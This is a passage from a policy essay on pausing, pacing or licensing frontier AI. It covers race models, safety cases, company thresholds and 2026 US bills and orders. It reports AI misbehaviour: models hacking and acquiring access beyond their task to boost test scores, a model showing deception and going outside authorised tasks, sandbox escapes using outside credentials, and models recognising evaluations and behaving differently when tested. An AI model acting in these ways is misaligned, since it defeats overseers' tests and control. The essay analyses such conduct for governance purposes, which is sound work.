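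Earlier warnings relied heavily on the argument that a system with almost any goal has reasons to acquire access and resources. In these incidents, models with the trivial goal of a better test score acquired both illegally, and their developer was slow to notice. That makes loss of control more than conceivable. But the models were being tested on hacking, so attacking computers was their task, and the victim stopped the intrusion. Extinction would require a model to survive a determined effort to shut it down and to do harm from which people couldn't recover, and the incidents tested neither.

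How much the incidents should change someone's mind depends on how surprising they would be if future AI were controllable. Suppose they are twice as likely if advanced AI will escape control as if it won't. Someone who put the chance of escape at 5% should then raise it to about 9.5%, just past the 9.1% threshold in the earlier example. Someone who put it at 0.1% should raise it to only 0.2%. The same incidents can therefore lead one reasonable person to support a halt while another still does not.

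Insiders' risk estimates don't settle whether to pause or pace frontier AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Drake Thomas, a colleague who signed the July letter, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction at roughly 40%, though he calls the number very approximate. These are informed judgments by people who see unreleased models, but there is no record of past catastrophes to check them against.

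### Objections to a pause

Some critics fear that a temporary pause would become permanent. Germany announced a three-month halt for its older reactors in 2011, and they never reopened. An AI pause could easily become permanent too if the law demanded proof of safety, because a model might hide its intentions even under close examination. Enforcement would also become harder each year. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year, a $1 billion project today will cost about $1 million in ten years. Governments would then have to monitor a great many people, perhaps very intrusively.

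The recombinant DNA moratorium ended, so a pause doesn't have to become permanent. A law could make the pause expire unless legislators vote to renew it. This is a good safeguard against permanence for a pause of six months or a year, though the German example shows that politicians can choose to renew. It doesn't help supporters of the treaty, who accept that the halt may be long. They need to say how much surveillance they would tolerate to maintain it.

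In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose objected to a pause on the grounds that safety research needs capable models. She argued that researchers learn by trying methods on real systems and correcting their mistakes, so a pause would leave them studying old models. A commentator quoted by thezvi argues that a year's pause in the days of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have changed nothing, but that six extra months could be decisive now because AI agents make the best safety researchers so much faster. Together, these points are reasons to prefer a late pause to an early one, which is also Bostrom's position.

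Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, doubts that building stronger models will answer the main question in time. In an interview with Reed (2026), he points out that all the evidence so far comes from models that are still below human level in important respects. He expects models to behave differently once they surpass the people supervising them, and present experiments tell us little about that stage. The same doubt applies to a pause spent only on testing existing models. Irving proposes adding mathematical theory and small experiments designed to reproduce the problems of supervising a superior system. If he is right, researchers could do much of the useful work without a new frontier model.

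Bostrom warns that a pause could also do more harm than good if it is badly implemented. Developers might go on collecting chips and ideas, then use them all at once when the pause ends. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* applies this worry to the *AI 2040* scenario. Anyone who broke the agreement could immediately use every banned technique and might reach superintelligence within a week. Fear of a breakout would tempt others to go first, and the number of companies and countries able to break out would grow during the 2030s.

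The AI Futures Project accepts that this is a problem and has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as part of its international plan. It regards the danger as smaller for an American slowdown, which could last only about a year. The objection therefore gets stronger the longer a halt lasts, which is a difficulty for people who think safety research needs decades.

### Whether China would stop

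The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told reporters that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". If China won't pause, a long American halt would give up the lead and leave the danger in place, but a shorter slowdown might not. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if America halted, because Chinese developers now learn from American models. On those figures, America could slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close.

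The year is an estimate by a group that favours pacing, and a government that relied on it would need good intelligence about Chinese progress. Speed doesn't guarantee a lead either, because American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, and a rapid advance could reach China almost at once. Slowing down while improving security might even lengthen the lead.

Bessent's forecast also treats China's decision as fixed. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each country would prefer mutual restraint but will race if it doubts that the other will hold back. Racing looks attractive on the assumptions that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman start from these assumptions and argue that a country that believed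 them would also have reason to attack a rival about to win. They add that racing would increase the danger of losing control of the AI and would undermine liberal democracy.

If the problem is trust, each country has to be able to check on the other. By Anthropic's standard, quoted in CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. Nobody can do that reliably today. This is a serious objection to relying on a treaty soon, and a good reason to develop the equipment and inspections a treaty would need.

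### The case that people can slow down

Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay mentioned earlier, thinks people in AI dismissed slowing down too quickly. Grace questions the comparison with an arms race, because a country gains nothing by building AI first if that AI kills its citizens. Societies already hold back valuable work for ethical or safety reasons, for example by requiring long trials for new medicines. Such cases show that restraint is possible, though few of the technologies held back promised as much money or military power as AI.

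Irving thinks coordination may be easier than it looks, because agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could be enough. He is also not very worried about lost growth. People have barely learned to use existing models, so he expects them to keep finding valuable uses for years even if all new training stopped. He admits stronger models would do more, and probably more cheaply.

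Irving's boldest claim is that a company could rationally stop alone. He argues that the situation has become very dangerous and that one company's decision to stop makes it easier for others to follow. He rejects the usual reply that AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which going ahead is best for each of them whatever the others do, although all would prefer mutual restraint. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* also disputes that the race has this structure.

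Irving acknowledges that his conclusion depends on how dangerous AI is. It also depends on which company stops. If the most careful developer stops and nobody follows, less careful ones will build the first very powerful system. If its decision persuades two rivals to stop as well, the danger may fall sharply. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, criticized the executives who signed the letter, saying they could just stop.

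Other critics suspect those executives of wanting rules that keep out smaller rivals. The executives' lobbying is one way to check, because a company that sincerely wants a verifiable slowdown should welcome outside inspection. The New York legislator Alex Bores, quoted by Axios, accuses OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory audits. His accusation is a reason to doubt the company's commitment, but it doesn't affect whether its scientists are right about the danger.

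### How competition favours going ahead

Competition can make companies reckless, just as fear of blame can make a drug agency timid. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers, staff and investors, while the whole world shares the benefit of the reduced danger. It can therefore choose a speed that is bad for humanity even if everyone in the company reasons well. Loss aversion also pushes many shareholders towards going ahead, because they already count on gains from AI and will experience a pause as a loss. About 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

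Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that first appeared in December 2025, models the race mathematically. Two rivals are close to deploying artificial general intelligence. Let *V* be its value, *S* the share of that value that goes to whoever comes second, π the chance that the system is safe, *D* the harm that a catastrophe does to each rival, and *I* the cost of deploying. The average results are

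Leader: (1 − *S*) × π*V* − (1 − π) × *D* − *I*

Follower: *S* × π*V* − (1 − π) × *D*

The catastrophe term, (1 − π) × *D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a rival compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), regardless of the size of the catastrophe.

Suppose the winner takes a prize worth 100 units unless there is a catastrophe. Deployment costs 10 units, and there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which each rival would lose 1,000. On average, the leader loses 20 units and the follower loses 100, so each rival is 80 units better off leading. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, the leader loses 920 and the follower 1,000, and the difference is still 80. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of values in which rivals deploy at an expected loss. This range grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

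Concern about safety can make developers race faster. If a developer thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 85%, the margin in favour of leading rises from 80 units to 130, or to 580 with the larger catastrophe. The people who fear AI most then have the greatest reason to hurry, as long as they trust themselves more than their competitors. Tan notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their work in roughly this way, but at most one of these companies can be the safest.

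Tan's result depends on comparing only two outcomes, leading and following. If neither rival deploys, both get zero, which is better than losing 20 by leading. Let *q* be the chance that the rival will deploy even if you hold back, and suppose that otherwise neither of you deploys. Waiting then loses 100*q* units on average, so it is better than leading when *q* is below 20%. With the larger catastrophe, waiting is better when *q* is below 92%. The size of the catastrophe therefore affects the choice unless the rival is certain to deploy.

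*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reaches a compatible conclusion. As Tan summarises their model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the model describes a choice made before the race starts, whereas today's rivals are already accelerating. That is a reason to think *q* is high, but not that it is 100%. Inspections could make restraint rational by lowering *q*.

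Tan proposes two other remedies. Developers could post a large deposit that they forfeit if they deploy a system without independent safety certification. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to make a rival behave as society would want. Nobody could pay that if *D* is the loss of everything, but a smaller deposit would still help. Governments could also guarantee the loser a share of the prize. In the first example above, a share of about 48% would remove the incentive to deploy too early.

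According to Tan, a limited disaster won't slow the race unless it changes these payoffs. The events of 2026 only partly fit this prediction. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused its model training, and no treaty or deposit had forced it to. But OpenAI soon released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra.

A simple way to check for this bias is to ask a developer whether it would work at the same speed if all its rivals stopped for a year. If it would slow down to do more safety work, its present speed reflects competition, and its decision to go ahead is no evidence that going ahead is wise. The July letter's signers come close to admitting this when they blame "intense competitive pressure" for the reluctance to slow down alone.

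### Three proposals put through the tests

The next table applies the earlier tests to an indefinite ban on superintelligence, a one-year pause on more capable models, and the preparations requested in the July letter. The percentages come from the running example of a technology with a 5% chance of being unsafe.

| Test | Indefinite ban | One-year pause | Building the means to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
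| Does it treat today's AI as ideal without a reason? | Passes if the reason is danger beyond today's level | Passes if the reason is time to prepare | Passes, since it changes neither capability nor pace |
| Does its precautionary rule also forbid the remedy? | Fails if any conceivable catastrophe triggers the rule | Passes if the evidence for AI danger is better than for danger from pausing | Passes unless governments are likely to misuse the tools |
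| Is the harm likely enough? | Depends on the chance of harm, which must exceed 9.1% | Depends on what the delay gives up | Passes even at a low chance of harm, if preparation is cheap |
| Will people learn enough? | Fails if a safe, practical test could catch most unsafe systems | Depends on whether tests catch more than 38% of unsafe systems | Passes, since it keeps both choices open |
| What ends it? | Fails without a measurable condition | Passes if renewal requires a new decision | Passes if someone reviews the tools regularly |
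| What will rivals do? | Depends on the chance that they go ahead anyway | Depends on the lead, from four months to about a year | Passes, since nobody falls behind |

Of these proposals, the case for banning superintelligence depends most on disputed numbers. Ana and Ben, who disagreed about how bad a failure could be, would disagree about the ban too. The ban on mirror bacteria was easier to defend because it meant giving up little. Banning superintelligence might mean giving up cures for most diseases, so supporters should explain how much of that benefit specialised AI could provide, and describe test results that would persuade them to lift the ban.

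The 38% figure for the one-year pause assumes that the delay loses 20 units of benefit. If Irving is right that existing models would keep the economy growing, the loss might be only 5 units. Tests would then need to catch only 9.5% of unsafe systems to justify the pause. If patients die because a better model isn't available, the loss could be much greater than 20 units. Both sides should therefore try to estimate what people would go without during a year with only existing models.

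Building the means to slow down is a good proposal because it requires so little. In the running example, being able to wait for perfect tests instead of going ahead adds 31 units on average. Even if the preparations have only a 10% chance of making that wait possible, they are worth about 3 units. IFP's recommendations include research on how to verify what data centres are doing and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. Much of this would be useful even if automated AI research turned out to be harmless.

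Preparation has its own dangers. Tools for inspecting data centres could help a government control its critics or punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project thinks a uniform limit on computing power is harder to abuse than a risk cap, because it is difficult to prove that a risk assessor is biased. Preparation can also become a substitute for action. Soares complains that the July letter plays down the danger. He argues that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapsing, officials would close it immediately.

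People who support only preparation can answer him by stating in advance what would make them slow down. IFP suggests setting thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research and encouraging any company that crosses one to move staff and computing power to safety work or to new uses of existing models. Supporters of restraint can likewise state what would make them decide against it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports building the ability to restrain AI, but accepts that new evidence could outweigh the case for using it.

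## Judging proposals for approval before training or release

An approval requirement holds back only the models that fail to meet its conditions, while a pause holds back every model above a certain level of capability, including the safe ones. The requirement amounts to a pause if no model can pass, and it only adds paperwork if every model passes. Arguments about approval requirements are therefore mostly about the quality of the test, who applies it and what happens if the reviewers reach no decision.

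In the running example, a technology has a 5% chance of being unsafe, and going ahead gains 45 units on average. Suppose a gate catches a share *c* of unsafe models and wrongly stops a share *f* of safe ones. If the review takes no time, the average result is

45 + 50*c* − 95*f*

The gate is an improvement whenever *c* is more than 1.9 times *f*. Reviews take time, but usually much less than a pause. If a year's delay loses 20 units of benefit, a month's delay loses about 1.7. A month-long review that never fails a safe model is worth having if it catches just over 3% of unsafe ones, compared with 38% for a one-year pause. Someone can therefore consistently oppose a pause and support a gate.

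If approval is required before training, evaluators have no model to test and have to rely on forecasts from smaller ones. Waiting until release gives them better evidence but may be too late. The break-ins of 2026 happened while companies were testing their models, so approval before release would not have prevented them. It also would not cover a model that a company keeps to itself and uses to automate its own research.

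### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise that if a model has a particular dangerous ability, specific safeguards will be in place before the developer goes further. For example, a company might promise that if a model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon, it will protect the weights from theft and block requests for such help before releasing the model. Anthropic published an early policy of this kind in September 2023, modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define which risks they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

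These commitments appeal to people because they can agree on the same rule while disagreeing about the danger. Ana, who fears a catastrophe, expects a model to reach the threshold soon. Ben expects none ever will, so by his own estimate he gives up almost nothing by signing. If he still refuses, he may think the threshold is badly chosen or the safeguards are useless. If he has no such objection, he may be biased towards going ahead. One can likewise ask Ana whether she would let development continue as long as models stay below the threshold.

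It is usually easier to tell whether a model has a dangerous ability than whether the safeguards against it are good enough. A safety case addresses the second problem with a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The developer has to make the argument but can choose how, so the regulator doesn't need to write a detailed rule for every new design.

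Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, describe four kinds of argument that an AI developer could make:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- The model might be able to cause one, but controls such as monitoring and restricted access would prevent it.
- The model could get past the controls but would not try to do harm.
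- Other AI systems that people have good reason to trust judge the model to be safe.

The first argument becomes harder to make as models improve, and developers then have to rely on the others, for which the evidence is weaker.

Status quo bias can also skew a safety case towards approval. In 2006, a British Nimrod, a type of military aircraft that had been in service for more than 30 years, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. A company that has released ten models without a disaster could easily make the same assumption about the eleventh. One precaution is to pay a separate team to write the case against release.

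### Two company gates under pressure

OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that it had planned to release in October 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI has since said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

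This is good evidence that a company's own release checks can stop it from releasing a model it wanted to sell. The delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But the public can't tell from the release alone whether the successor was safer or only better at passing the tests.

A company's approval process also depends on employees who are willing to report bad results. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers say they fear the affair has discouraged open disagreement. If it has, that would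 weaken the approval process, whoever is right about the dismissals.

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if a careful developer stops while others continue, less careful ones will set the pace and the world may become less safe. In November, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The organisers cited the dropped commitments, and more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

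Anthropic's reason is relevant, but rivals were already competing in 2023, so the company could have written the exception into its original policy. A promise to pause unless a rival with an equally capable model goes ahead commits a company to less, but outsiders can rely on it more than on an absolute promise that the company withdraws as the stakes rise. Outsiders can check a company for bias towards going ahead by asking whether it loosened a threshold because it learned that the danger was smaller or because the threshold had become harder to keep.

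### A voluntary review that hardened

The American government began with a voluntary scheme. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The order could therefore miss a model that deceives its users but is poor at hacking. It also states that nothing in the section that sets up this scheme authorises mandatory licensing.

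Less than two weeks earlier, President Trump had postponed signing a similar policy over concerns that it could weaken America's technological lead, as Newsday (2026) reported. The May draft would have allowed 90 days of access, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and some industry officials wanted 14. In the running example, reviews of 90, 30 and 14 days lose about 4.7, 1.6 and 0.7 units on average. The extra 60 days in the May draft would have been worthwhile only if evaluators used them to catch at least another 6% of unsafe models. Both sides of such a dispute should say what evaluators could find in the time they propose.

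The review soon became less voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and by 8 July the administration had cleared a broad release. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress. The think tank, a critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but it fears that a president could approve a friendly company's model and hold back its competitor's.

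The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and kept it secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish it. The government has good reason to keep some test questions secret, since developers could train models to pass them, but it could still publish the standard and its reasons for each decision. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the government stopped a model by mistake, approved one by mistake, or made the decision as a favour.

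Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start work before the standards are ready.

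### Three bills in Congress

In 2023, OpenAI called for governments to license powerful models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that an emerging consensus has since favoured requiring companies to write and publish safety frameworks. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have passed laws built around transparency, such frameworks and incident reports. But Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a bill that would require a form of federal approval. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would let developers deploy advanced models only if they took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

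By December 2026, Congress had three more serious proposals, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
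|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Condition for release | Approval in advance | Meeting federal safety standards, with a power to block release | No binding federal safety standards, but a power to block dangerous models |
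| Covers internal use | Approval applies to release | Yes | Yes, in the July version |
| Limits on capability growth | No direct limits | The regulator could require them | No direct limits |

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, is the clearest example of licensing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had already praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act would go further, and is the only one of the three that combines a gate with pacing. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge of development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

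In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors argue that companies now write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Maloy, the bill's only Republican sponsor, wants companies to show they have "done their homework" before a model goes into wide use. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in the middle of 2027, those measures would begin around the end of 2028. By some of the AI Futures Project's forecasts, aggressive pacing should have started before then.

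The FRONTIER Act would leave release as the default. Under the July version, described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then order restrictions on the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. Each order would state what the developer had to do to end it, and the Secretary would have to justify it if the developer demanded a hearing.

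These safeguards make the July bill unusually good at preventing a mistaken stop, but it is weaker against a mistaken approval because the government can act only when the danger is imminent. Suppose evaluators found that each new model was somewhat better at escaping control, but no particular disaster was imminent. The Secretary might have no grounds for an order until the model that escaped, and by then an order could be too late.

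Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. A company spokesperson said the draft contained sensible policies that Congress should act on. The July FRONTIER Act uses almost the same figures, so the difference between the bills can't be the size of the harm. How strict such a threshold is depends on how likely the harm must be and how much proof the government needs.

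### When a model suspects a test

All these gates rely on tests, which models increasingly recognise. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Anthropic tested the released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in a sandbox (a closed environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Some of that drop is probably real improvement, but Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its real-world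 behaviour harder to predict.

A model's good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety if the model suspects it is being tested, though suspicion doesn't prove that it would behave worse unobserved. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspected nothing, 100 test cases would almost certainly expose it. If it suspects a test in 96 of them, only the other four can expose it, and the chance that at least one does is 34%. With 500 cases and the same rate of suspicion, that chance rises to 88%. More testing therefore helps, but the cases that don't arouse suspicion may also be the ones that give the model the least opportunity to do harm.

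Suppose the same 100-case test also fails 20% of safe models, perhaps because its artificial scenarios provoke odd but harmless behaviour. The next table shows how much the test result should change an evaluator's estimate of the risk. In the running example, stopping is right only if that estimate is above 9.1%.

| Risk before the test | Risk after a pass | Risk after a failure | Right decision |
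|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.1% | 8.3% | Go ahead either way |
| 15% | 12.6% | 23.3% | Stop either way |

This is another case of low d′, where the evidence is too poor to change the decision. Approving a model because it passed gives the public false assurance, and an official who starts at 5% and refuses a model because it failed gives up an average gain of about 9 units. Either official can point to the test result, so a weak test can protect an official from blame without improving the decision.

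Suspecting that a situation is staged can also make models behave worse. In some of the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. A failure in a staged test may therefore either exaggerate or understate the danger.

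Some kinds of evidence depend less on hiding the test from the model. To test controls, evaluators can assume the model is hostile, tell it to attack, and see whether the controls stop it. They still need to know that the model is attacking as well as it can. Evaluators working inside a company, as in the SAFE AI Act, could also study records of ordinary use, where the model is less likely to treat the situation as a test. Companies would have to protect customers' privacy, but access to these records could be the best argument for having evaluators on site.

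### Defaults, delays and expiry dates

Readers can use the signs of institutional conservatism described earlier to judge approval requirements before any agency has had time to become overcautious. The same signs also help identify requirements that are too easy to meet.

| Question | A company's own threshold | June 2026 federal review | Licensing | Emergency orders, as in the July FRONTIER Act |
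|---|---|---|---|---|
| What evidence secures release? | Whatever the company's current policy requires | The government keeps the framework secret | Whatever standard the regulator sets | None, because the government has to show the danger |
| What if nobody decides? | The company's managers can go ahead | The company can formally go ahead | The model waits, unless the law sets a deadline | The model stays available, and existing orders lapse |
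| Does anyone count the cost of delay? | The company counts its own lost sales | The order limits access to 30 days but requires no estimate | Only if the law requires it | Verifiers weigh benefits against risk |
| Does the rule expire? | The company can rewrite it at any time | A president can revoke it at any time | Only if Congress sets an end date | Each order expires after 45 or 90 days |

Licensing is the design most exposed to officials' fear of blame. A deadline keeps them from refusing by doing nothing, but an understaffed agency may not finish its reviews in time. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which supports mandatory vetting, says CAISI's $15 million budget is too small to assess models systematically. If five developers each submitted four models a year, CAISI would have $750,000 for each review, even if it did nothing else. An agency this small would hold up safe models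 if it had no deadline, and it would let through models that nobody had examined if approval were automatic after 30 days.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about a proposed framework, whose approval requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that with only about five frontier developers, government testing might be faster and more independent than creating a private industry of assessors. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* raises the question of capacity for the FRONTIER Act too.

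Supporters of private verifiers have a reasonable answer. The newsletter Policy Gradients argues that specialists in the AI industry have more expertise and capacity than the government, and that licensing verifiers avoids writing technical standards into law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, says in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work. Keeping technical standards out of law also makes rules less likely to outlast the reasons for them.

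The difficulty is that a developer would choose and pay its own verifier. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories and paid them from a central fund. Auditors chosen by the factories tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they visited then polluted less. The July FRONTIER Act would have a government auditor report every year on whether verifiers were independent. Assigning verifiers at random would probably do more to keep them independent, and companies could use the same method for the auditors they promised under the accord.

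### Is advance approval worth its price?

Scholars at the Cato Institute and other libertarians object that licensing favours large companies, which can afford the lawyers and the tests, and gives officials power over products that nobody has shown to be harmful. The events of June lend some support to the objection about officials' power, since a government that can withhold approval can also threaten to do so. The objection about small companies is easier to answer, because the July FRONTIER Act would require a verifier only for developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Those thresholds would exempt start-ups, but also any small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

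Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Someone who trusts California more than the federal government could oppose that bill and still want strict approval requirements.

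Third Way argues that the United States should vet powerful AI models before they reach the public, as it does cars, medicines and nuclear technology. These examples support different kinds of vetting. A drug company needs the government's approval, but American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and the government can order a recall of cars that don't. Self-certification works tolerably well for cars because a recall can still fix most of those already on the road.

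The same consideration can settle what should happen when an evaluator misses a deadline. If a company can withdraw a model, automatic approval risks relatively little, provided that monitoring continues and the model can't do lasting damage before anyone notices. If the company wants to publish the weights, it should have to wait until someone has examined the model. A law could set both defaults, and the agency would then have to explain why it delayed a model that can be withdrawn or let a company publish weights before an examination.
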